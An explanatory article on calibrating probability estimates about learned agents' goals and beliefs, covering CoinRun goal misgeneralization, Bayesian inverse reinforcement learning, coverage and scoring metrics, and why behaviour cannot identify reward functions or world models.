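# Calibration of uncertainty estimates about the goals and beliefs of learned agents

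## What a calibrated estimate of an agent's goals or beliefs is

A forecaster is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a weather service is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it announced a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to judgements about a learned agent, which is a system, usually a neural network, that learned how to choose actions through training rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The agent's goal is not written in its source code, so an observer, who may be a person or another program, has to infer it from the agent's actions or from the activity inside its network. The result is usually a probability distribution, such as 60% for one goal, 30% for another and 10% for everything else. Such estimates are calibrated if the goals given a 60% probability turn out to be correct 60% of the time, and likewise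 for every other probability.

### The coin or the right-hand end

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had required the same behaviour, so an observer who watched only training levels could not have told which goal an agent had learned.

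Such an observer may want to know three things. The first is the agent's goal, which most of the literature writes as a reward function that gives each state or output a score. The second is what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines a belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from the agent's internal model, for instance that a jump from this ledge will clear the pit with probability 0.8. The third is that internal model, called the world model, which describes how the environment responds to actions and may be explicit or only implied by the agent's behaviour. The observer can use these terms without taking a view on what happens inside the network. Bellot and colleagues use them in the sense that a bear hibernates *as if* it believed that cold makes food scarce. Attributing beliefs in this way is useful because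 it lets the observer predict behaviour.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent's goal, world model and policy, the rule by which it picks actions, are related. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's own result derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each inference treats two of the three as known, so a mistake about one leads to a mistake about another. For example, an agent that runs past a coin may not want coins, or it may want them but fail to recognise one that is not beside a wall.

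The agent's uncertainty also differs from the observer's. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) made this distinction for experiments on human subjects in *Observing the Observer (I)*: the subject infers the state of the world from sensory input, and the experimenter infers from the subject's responses what the subject has inferred. In CoinRun, the agent's 80% is the probability it gives to clearing the pit. An observer who cannot read that figure directly might be 60% sure that it lies between 70% and 90%. The agent is calibrated if jumps that it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time, and the observer is calibrated if judgements about agents held with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. An observer can therefore be well calibrated about a badly calibrated agent, for example by correctly reporting that it gives 80% to jumps that fail half the time. Formal treatments include both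 kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, the agent's belief is a probability distribution over states, and the observer infers the agent's goals and beliefs together from its actions.

Jessica points out in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that probabilities about probabilities generally have no ground truth to check them against. An observer's claims about an agent's beliefs can be checked only where there is a fact about what the agent believes, for instance because the experimenters gave the agent that belief.

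### Prior, posterior and coverage

Before watching the agent, the observer has a prior, a probability distribution over the possible goals. Suppose it is 90% for the coin and 10% for the right-hand end, on the theory that training usually instils the goal it rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the distribution after the evidence:

$$p(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal})\; p(\text{goal})}{p(\text{behaviour})}$$

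The factor $p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal})$ comes from an assumed model of how goals produce actions, most often the Boltzmann-rational model, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. On training levels, the agent is equally likely to run to the right under either goal, so the posterior stays at 90 to 10 however long the observer watches.

Moving the coin helps distinguish the two goals less than one might expect, because an agent can run into the coin by accident. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a policy cycling at random through rightward moves still picked up the coin on 55.5% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the trained agent. Suppose that a real coin-seeker would succeed on 95% of levels and an agent heading for the right-hand end on 55.5%. If the agent collects the coin on one such level, the observer's probability for the coin goal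 rises from 90% to 94%. If it misses, the probability falls to about 50%, and the observer needs several more levels to determine which goal the agent has.

When the unknown is a number, such as the weight that the agent's reward function gives to the coin, the observer can report a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Many ranges hold 90%, and the usual choice is the smallest. Coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value over many cases. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a thesis on statistical inference with scientific simulators, writes the expected coverage at level $1-\alpha$ as

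$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(\theta \in \Theta_{\hat p(\theta \mid x)}(1-\alpha)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value, $x$ is the evidence, $\hat p(\theta \mid x)$ is the observer's posterior, and $\Theta$ is the credible region computed from that posterior. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the region contains $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. In practice, one draws many pairs of $\theta$ and $x$ and counts how often the region contains $\theta$. If 90% intervals contain it in 90% of cases, the observer is calibrated at that level. The observer is overconfident if they contain it in only 70% of cases, and underconfident if they contain it in 99%.

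Intervals make little sense for a short list of goals. *Diagnostic tools for approximate Bayesian computation using the coverage property* (Prangle, Blum and colleagues, 2013) gives a definition of coverage that doesn't use them. Coverage holds if each goal is the true one in a fraction $w$ of the cases in which the observer assigns it probability $w$, for every $w$ that occurs.

### Three standards under one name

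"The posterior is well calibrated" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Calibration may mean that the estimate is computed correctly. Given the prior and the assumed model of the agent, Bayes' rule determines one exact posterior. Computing it is rarely feasible, so practical algorithms return an approximation, which can be judged by how close it is to the exact posterior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on small gridworlds, where a slow sampling method can draw from the exact posterior. Closeness alone doesn't show whether an approximation is too narrow or too wide. Delaunoy gives an example of two approximations, one of each kind, that a classifier tells apart from the exact posterior equally well. They are equally good by that measure, but only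 the narrow one will rule out goals that it should have kept.

Calibration may also mean that the intervals cover the truth on average over the prior. To test this, one repeatedly draws a goal from the prior, simulates an agent that has it, infers the goal, and counts how often the interval contains the true one. Prangle and colleagues prove that the exact posterior always passes this test, so a correct computation guarantees average coverage. But Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) stress in *Bayesian workflow* that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for any single true value. Our observer of training levels always reports a 90% probability that the agent's goal is the coin. That is exactly right across the population that the prior describes, but the observer is confidently wrong about every agent in it whose goal is the right-hand end,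 even though the computation is correct.

Calibration also averages over the evidence. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (2023) defines coverage for a single dataset separately from coverage averaged over datasets. Intervals that contain the truth 80% of the time for half of the possible observations and 100% of the time for the other half count as calibrated 90% intervals.

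Most people instead want stated confidence to match the record on real agents, which no theorem guarantees. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin at the end of every level consistently went for the end, across repeated training runs. An observer with the 90% prior could watch those agents on training levels, compute the exact posterior, and pass every simulated test that draws its goals from that prior, yet be wrong about nearly all of the agents. Gelman and colleagues note that good inference on data simulated from the assumed model does not guarantee sensible inference on real data, but that a method that fails even on the simulated data has little hope on real data.

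A good record can also exist without the other two. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. They used labelled examples to fit a rescaling, which brought nearly every confidence score they tried close to the observed accuracy. Those scores were not posteriors under any stated prior, so there was no exact posterior to match. Building such a record requires agents whose true goals or beliefs are known, and the record applies to agents like those.

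### The observer who always returns the prior

Average coverage can be correct even when an observer has learned nothing about any particular agent, which matters a good deal for goal inference. If the prior is correct, an observer who ignores all behaviour and answers "90% coin, 10% right-hand end" for every agent is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the agents do pursue the coin. The same is true of intervals, since the central 90% of the prior contains, by definition, 90% of the values drawn from it. Prangle and colleagues prove both results.

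So a coverage test needs to be used with a second measure. Delaunoy suggests the expected information gain, $\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}[\log p(\theta \mid x) - \log p(\theta)]$, which measures how much more log-probability the posterior gives the true value than the prior does, on average. It is zero for the observer who returns the prior. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, include both criteria in their objective. They look for the posterior that gives the true value the highest expected log-probability among those that are calibrated at every level.

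An observer whose estimate gains no information over the prior may still be a good one. On training levels, the behaviour fits both goals equally well, so the exact posterior equals the prior. An observer who weighed the evidence and one who never looked at it will give the same answer there, and only a level with a moved coin can tell them apart.

### Scoring a list of judgements

Tests on real systems usually yield a list of answers, each with a confidence $\hat y$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y$ that is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

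$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none.

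Suppose ten agents are trained on different mixtures of CoinRun levels, and seven learn to pursue the right-hand end of the level while three learn to pursue the coin. Three observers each estimate, for every agent, the probability that it pursues the right-hand end. The first observer gives 70% for every agent. The other two have noticed a difference in behaviour that divides the agents into a group of six and a group of four. All six agents in the first group pursue the right-hand end, but only one of the four in the second group does.

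| Observer | Confidence for the six | Confidence for the four | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Informed, overconfident | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The constant observer has a perfect ECE, the best in the table, but is useless for deciding which agents to worry about. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general weakness of binned measures, because a predictor that always returns the average puts everything in one bin, where the gap is zero. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this problem because it also penalises a failure to separate the cases, but for the same reason it does not normally reach zero even under perfect calibration. AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so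 it cannot distinguish the observer who says 20% from the one who says 80% about the same four agents. Torrielli and colleagues therefore report both ECE and AUROC.

Ten cases are too few to test calibration. With four agents in a bin, the share of correct answers can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so an observer whose 20% estimate is exactly right will still show a gap between that estimate and the observed share.

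### Acting on the number

Calibration matters most to someone who acts when a probability crosses a threshold, such as an auditor who must release or hold an agent. Torrielli and colleagues note that with an uncalibrated score the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose that releasing an agent with the wrong goal does nine times as much harm as holding a sound one. The auditor should then hold any agent whose probability of having the wrong goal exceeds 10%. If the estimate for the group of four above is 20%, the auditor holds them all, three of them needlessly. If the estimate is 5%, the auditor releases them all, including the one that heads for the end, which does three times as much harm as the three needless holds. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of methods that return a single best guess at a language model's objective, because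 the auditor cannot tell when the guess is fragile.

Not every use requires calibration. An auditor who has time to examine only a few agents by hand just needs a good ranking of which to examine first. Torrielli and colleagues think the ranking matters more than the exact probability when an auditor is looking for a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it might be.

Systems that act on an inferred goal need a calibrated estimate of it. In this case the machine is the observer, and a person's behaviour is the evidence. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot samples many candidate reward functions from its posterior and calculates how far its current policy falls short of the best policy for each. It takes a high quantile of these shortfalls as an upper bound on its actual shortfall, and uses the bound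 to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. If the posterior is too wide, the robot asks for demonstrations it doesn't need, whereas a posterior that is too narrow makes the bound too low, so the robot stops asking while it still has the goal wrong.

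## From observed actions to a distribution over goals

Updating on the moved-coin example required knowing how often a coin-seeker reaches the coin and how often an agent heading for the right-hand end happens to run into it. Observers rarely have such frequencies, because measuring them would require many agents known to have each possible goal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced a method that instead calculates these probabilities by assuming that an agent is more likely to take an action the better that action serves its goal.

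The observer knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take and how likely each action is to lead to each state, but not the reward function. The evidence is a list of states and the actions the agent took in them. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is pursuing reward rather than exploring, and that its policy stays the same. One of their examples is an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning.

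### Prior, value and likelihood

The choice of prior depends on what the observer expects of the task. A uniform prior treats every reward between two bounds as equally likely in every state. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a bell-shaped or similarly peaked prior centred on zero if most states have rewards near zero. If a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, they recommend a prior concentrated near the two bounds.

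Cognitive scientists developed a parallel idea to explain how people understand each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people infer goals by inverting a model of planning. Their prior covers a few candidate goals, such as places in a maze, and they assume the agent knows the maze, so they don't need to infer its beliefs. The prior can also be non-uniform, as in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which gives nearby goals a higher probability.

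The next step is to compute the value of each action under each candidate reward function. This value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. Suppose an agent in a corridor is three steps from a coin worth 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A step towards the coin has a value of $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$. A step away still has a value of $10 \times 0.9^4 \approx 6.6$, because the agent can turn round and reach the coin two steps later.

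The Boltzmann-rational likelihood turns these values into probabilities:

$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

Here $R$ is the candidate reward function and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. With $\beta = 1$, the agent in the corridor steps towards the coin 82% of the time. The model allows for random slips but not systematic irrationality.

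The denominator also depends on the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir fold it into a constant, whereas Bajgar and colleagues write it out. Without the denominator, a reward function that made every action valuable would gain support whatever the agent did.

Finally, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every observed action:

$$p(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto p(R) \prod_i p(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

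### Five identical actions

Take an agent with two possible goals and two actions. Each goal gives its own action a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, and the observer starts at even odds. Each time the agent takes the first action, the odds in favour of the first goal grow by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)}{1/(e^{\beta}+1)} = e^{\beta}$$

After five identical actions the odds are therefore $e^{5\beta}$ to 1.

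| Rationality coefficient | Chance that the agent takes its own goal's action | Odds after five identical actions | Probability of the favoured goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 12 to 1 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88% | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

Every row has the same behaviour and the same favoured goal, but a different assumed coefficient. That coefficient can decide whether the behaviour outweighs the prior. An observer who started at 99 to 1 against the favoured goal would give it a probability of 11% with a coefficient of 0.5 and 99.6% with a coefficient of 2. An observer who starts at even odds and assumes a coefficient of 2 when the true one is 0.5 will be 99.995% confident in judgements that are right about 92% of the time.

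The coefficient $\beta$ can also be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. The formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the actions are independent given the goal, which may not hold. Many trained networks always give the same output for the same input. If such an agent faces the same state five times, the last four actions add no evidence about its goal, but the formula gives each of them as much weight as the first.

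Ramachandran and Amir treat the coefficient as a fixed parameter that expresses confidence in the agent's competence. The observer can instead give it a prior and average over it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) does this for an assistant that infers what a person wants from actions and spoken requests. If 0.5 and 2 are equally likely beforehand, five identical actions give odds of 81 to 1. These odds are more cautious than 22,000 to 1, but they still depend on which coefficients the observer thought possible.

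### A planning problem for every guess

With two goals and two actions, the observer can calculate the posterior by hand. In larger problems, the observer must solve a planning problem to get the $Q^*$ in the likelihood for each candidate reward function. If the world is small and the list of goals is short, the observer can still do this for every goal and compute the exact posterior.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed how quickly this becomes impractical. One test problem was a maze with locked doors, about 100,000 states and three gems as candidate goals. After nearly an hour of computing, the standard method's action values had not converged, and its posterior still gave each gem a probability of one third. The paper's method assumes that the agent plans only part of its route at a time, so the observer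 needs to plan only as far ahead as the observed actions require. It took about three seconds to start, and halfway through the agent's path it gave the true gem a probability of 51% on average.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes the full calculation as intractable for real robot tasks and replaces it with a simpler one that checks whether a whole demonstration achieves a goal. This simplification produces a kind of false certainty. If a person holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the goal of placing it on the coaster gets a probability of zero.

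If the reward function has a separate number for every state, the candidates form a continuum and no observer can list them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the space of reward functions so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If 30% of the visited reward functions favour the coin, the posterior probability that the agent's reward function favours the coin is about 30%. Each move requires only the ratio of two posterior densities, so the observer never has to compute $p(\text{behaviour})$, which would require integrating over all reward functions.

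Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function on a grid and finds the best policy for it. Then it picks a neighbouring reward function and checks whether that policy is still the best. This check takes little computation because, for a fixed policy, values are a linear function of rewards. If another action is now better in some state, PolicyWalk plans again from the old policy, which usually needs only small changes. It always moves to the neighbour if the posterior density is higher there, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.

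Ramachandran and Amir checked the result on a problem with 16 states. They generated many reward functions, kept those that led the agent to the same behaviour, and plotted them next to PolicyWalk's samples. The two sets looked very similar. This is a sensible test of the posterior, but comparing scatter plots by eye can't measure coverage.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, save most of the planning by reversing the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes action values and derives the rewards from them with the Bellman equation:

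$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In the corridor, the first step towards the coin has a value of 8.1 and the best step after it has a value of 9. The reward for the first step is therefore $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$, which is correct because the coin is still two steps away. Calculating rewards from values takes one line of arithmetic, while calculating values from rewards takes a full round of planning. ValueWalk uses the values to calculate the likelihood and the derived rewards to calculate the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. It can also calculate the slope of the posterior, so it can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that makes long moves without rejecting most of them.

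ValueWalk's speed advantage over PolicyWalk grows with the size of the problem. On a grid of nine squares, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds for the equivalent of one independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.20. On 144 squares, the times were 246 and 0.77 seconds. Giving PolicyWalk the same Hamiltonian moves cut its time on the larger grid to 18 seconds, so the better moves and the reversed calculation both contribute. On the nine-square grid, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two algorithms' posteriors for any square's reward. This is good evidence that both compute the posterior correctly, but it doesn't test whether the coefficient is right, because both algorithms assume the same one.

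ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while a variational method, which fits a simple distribution instead of sampling, took 1 to 5 minutes.

### What "well calibrated" has meant in practice

Much of the work on inverse planning compares the model with people. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. The ratings, rescaled to sum to 1, agreed closely with the model's posteriors, even on fairly subtle inferences. For example, when the dot went round a wall instead of through a gap leading straight to one goal, both people and the model gave that goal less probability. Baker and colleagues chose the coefficient of 2 used in their examples because it best fitted the ratings. The agreement between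 people and the model supports the model as an account of human judgement, but both could be overconfident.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the Brier score as a measure of "well-calibrated inference". Its model inferred which of four gems a person and a robot were working together to fetch. Before anyone had moved or spoken, the model gave each gem a probability of 25% and had a Brier score of 0.19. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated if each gem is the goal equally often. The score improved to 0.09 with a spoken instruction, but that improvement reflects the extra information and doesn't show whether calibration improved as well. Ying and colleagues also chose the model's coefficient to match people's ratings rather than the correct answers.

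Another common measure is the average probability that the model gives to the true goal. In the 2024 study of spoken requests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report 74% for their model on the gem puzzles and 67% for people, and note that 100% is impossible where the evidence doesn't distinguish between the goals. Whether 74% is the right amount of confidence depends on how ambiguous the puzzles were. For a calibrated observer, this average equals the average sum of squared posterior probabilities, so a calibrated observer who always gives two goals equal probability should score 50%.

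Comparing this measure with how often the true goal ranks first can reveal miscalibration. In the 2020 study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested several methods on a computer-security problem with 20 possible attack goals. One version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which had access to the observed paths in advance, ranked the true goal first in every case by the halfway point. It was severely underconfident, giving that goal an average probability of only 24%. Their own method gave the true goal an average probability of 87% and ranked it first 87% of the time. An overconfident method that was almost certain every time and wrong in 13% of cases would produce the same figures, but the averages alone aren't enough to prove that theirs was overconfident.

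The most recent of these studies, *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026), describes its output as "a calibrated posterior over goals". Its method learns from recorded journeys how agents move towards each destination, without assuming that they plan rationally. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible paths, and then applies Bayes' rule. The study measures, among other things, how often an observer gives a probability of at least 92% to a wrong goal. A calibrated observer is wrong in at most 8% of the judgements it makes with that much confidence, so this rate can't exceed 8% of all its judgements. WoRD's rate was 4.6% in the simplest simulation, but 14% for vehicles at roundabouts and 17% for pedestrians at intersections. The last two rates were the lowest of any method tested on the real journeys, but both are above 8%, which implies overconfidence.

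The exact rates need some caution because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Anschel and Keren used a neural-network classifier for comparison at the roundabouts. It ranked the true exit first 63% of the time, so it was wrong 37% of the time. Yet they report that it was confidently wrong 48% of the time, which is impossible if both figures cover the same moments.

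## Goals and world models that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

An observer may be unable to work out an agent's goal even with a correct model of how the agent chooses, unlimited computing time and endless demonstrations. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the observer sees, more demonstrations from those situations can't distinguish them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. On the CoinRun training levels, the observer could resolve the ambiguity by moving the coin. Other ambiguities come from the mathematics of reward functions and are present on every level.

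### Reward functions that produce the same actions

An agent chooses by comparing the values of its actions, so its behaviour can't reveal a change in reward that leaves the comparison the same. Suppose the agent is three steps from a coin worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and we add 2 to the reward for every step. If the agent goes on acting forever, this adds $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ to the value of every action, so the best action doesn't change. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that constant shifts are harmless only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the level ends when the agent reaches the coin, walking there is now worth 13.5 and wandering forever is worth 20, so the agent would avoid the coin.

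Doubling every reward does not change the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the rationality coefficient, so only an observer who knows the coefficient can infer the scale of the rewards.

Potential shaping is a much larger family of changes. It gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

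$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the potential added at one step cancels against the potential subtracted at the next, until only $-\Phi(s)$ for the starting state remains. Every action available in that state therefore changes in value by the same amount. (States that end the episode must have a potential of zero, which is why the constant shift failed when the level ended at the coin.)

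The new reward function can look like a different goal. Let the potential of each square be the most the agent can earn from there, which is 8.1 three steps from the coin, 9 at two steps, 10 at one step and 0 at the coin. The first step towards the coin now earns $0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$, and the last one earns $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$. A first step away from the coin earns $0.9 \times 7.29 - 8.1 \approx -1.5$. Reaching the coin now earns nothing, and the agent loses reward only by moving away from it. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that dislikes moving away from it take the same actions with the same probabilities.

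How much of the reward function an observer can recover from behaviour depends on what the observer assumes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved for economic models of choice in 2002. If rewards depend on the state and the action, and the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the form of the agent's randomness, potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left. That ambiguity still leaves one free number per state, so with two actions in every state, half the dimensions of the reward function remain undetermined. The behaviour of an agent that never makes a mistake reveals even less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much.

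*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further ambiguity for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Only an action's expected reward affects behaviour, so redistributing reward among its possible outcomes does not change behaviour if the expected reward stays the same. Suppose a jump clears a pit 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for clearing it and 0 for falling in has the same expected value, 0.8, as a reward of 0 for clearing it and 4 for falling in. If walking round the pit earns 0.5, both agents jump. If the pit is then widened so that only 10% of jumps succeed, the expected rewards become 0.1 and 3.6, and only the agent rewarded for falling in still jumps.

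Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different effects in a new environment, then for any expected reward, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and assigns the action that expected reward in the new environment. They also stress that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. An observer who wants to predict the agent on more levels of the same kind doesn't need to know which of these reward functions it has.

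Evidence from other environments can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, provided the reward stays the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that no amount of watching expert policies can determine the constant.

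### What more evidence cannot correct

This has a direct consequence for calibration. Following Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, divide the unknown quantity into a part $\phi_I$ that the data can determine and a part $\phi_N$ that they say nothing further about once $\phi_I$ is known. As the evidence grows, the posterior for $\phi_I$ closes in on the true value, but for the other part

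$$p(\phi_N \mid \text{behaviour}) \to p(\phi_N \mid \phi_I)$$

The right-hand side is the prior, restricted to cases with the correct $\phi_I$. Learning $\phi_I$ can narrow the distribution of $\phi_N$ if the observer believed beforehand that the two were related. Otherwise, a correct posterior over $\phi_N$ is exactly as wide as the prior, however long the observer watches. A narrower posterior is a sign of error, and mean-field approximations can produce one.

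Suppose an observer's prior for the potential of some state is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the potential's standard deviation across real agents is 2. The observer's 90% intervals run from −1.64 to 1.64 and contain the true value for only 59% of agents. Observing more behaviour does not improve this coverage. If the observer could measure the potential directly, 100 measurements, each with an error of standard deviation 1, would raise coverage to 89.5% despite the bad prior.

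In Gustafson's account, the credible interval for a single agent settles on a fixed range with unlimited data. That range either contains the truth or doesn't, so the interval's coverage over repeated datasets from that agent is either 100% or 0%. The agents for whom a 90% interval always fails make up exactly 10% of the prior. Gustafson also proves that this share is the same at every value of the identified part, so learning everything that behaviour can reveal doesn't make failure any less likely.

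### Two models of the same patients

The same problem arises when inferring an agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden random factors. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. The agent chooses the decision $d$ that maximises expected utility under its own model, where the utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1.

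The observer sees which decisions lead to which outcomes in the training environment. To connect these observations with the agent's beliefs, Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in that environment. That is, $\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V)$ for every decision $d$, where $V$ is the set of observed variables, $P$ gives the real frequencies and $\hat P$ gives the agent's beliefs. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that tried every decision many times during training.

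The observer wants to predict the agent after an intervention that fixes some variables $Z$ at a value $z$. An agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is worse than some alternative in every world model that fits the observations, so that the observer can rule it out. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, in a context $c$ that the agent can see, the observer can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

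$$\frac{u_d\,q_d}{q_d+r_d} \;>\; \frac{u_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}$$

For each decision, $u$ is the average utility in training when the agent sees $c$ and $Z$ equals $z$, $q$ is the probability of that combination, and $r$ is the probability that $Z$ has some other value. The first fraction is the lowest utility that $d$ could have in any model that fits, and the second is the highest that $d^*$ could have. The training data show what happens when $Z$ already equals $z$. For all other cases, the formula uses the lowest possible utility for $d$ and the highest possible utility for $d^*$.

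Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients are of five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Blood pressure $Z$ is either 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 is good. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives the outcomes under A and B, in that order.

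| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly. In the first model, the success rates with the drug are 20% for A and 80% for B. In the second, they are 80% for A and 40% for B. An agent with the first model will choose B and an agent with the second will choose A, but we cannot tell from the training data which model the agent has.

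The theorem gives the full range of possibilities. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so B succeeds with at least 40% of patients and A with at least 20%. The other 60% of patients could succeed or fail with either treatment. In the worst case for B, B succeeds with 40% and A with 80%, so the agent's preference for B over A is at least −0.4. In the worst case for A, A succeeds with 20% and B with 100%, so the preference for A over B is at least −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

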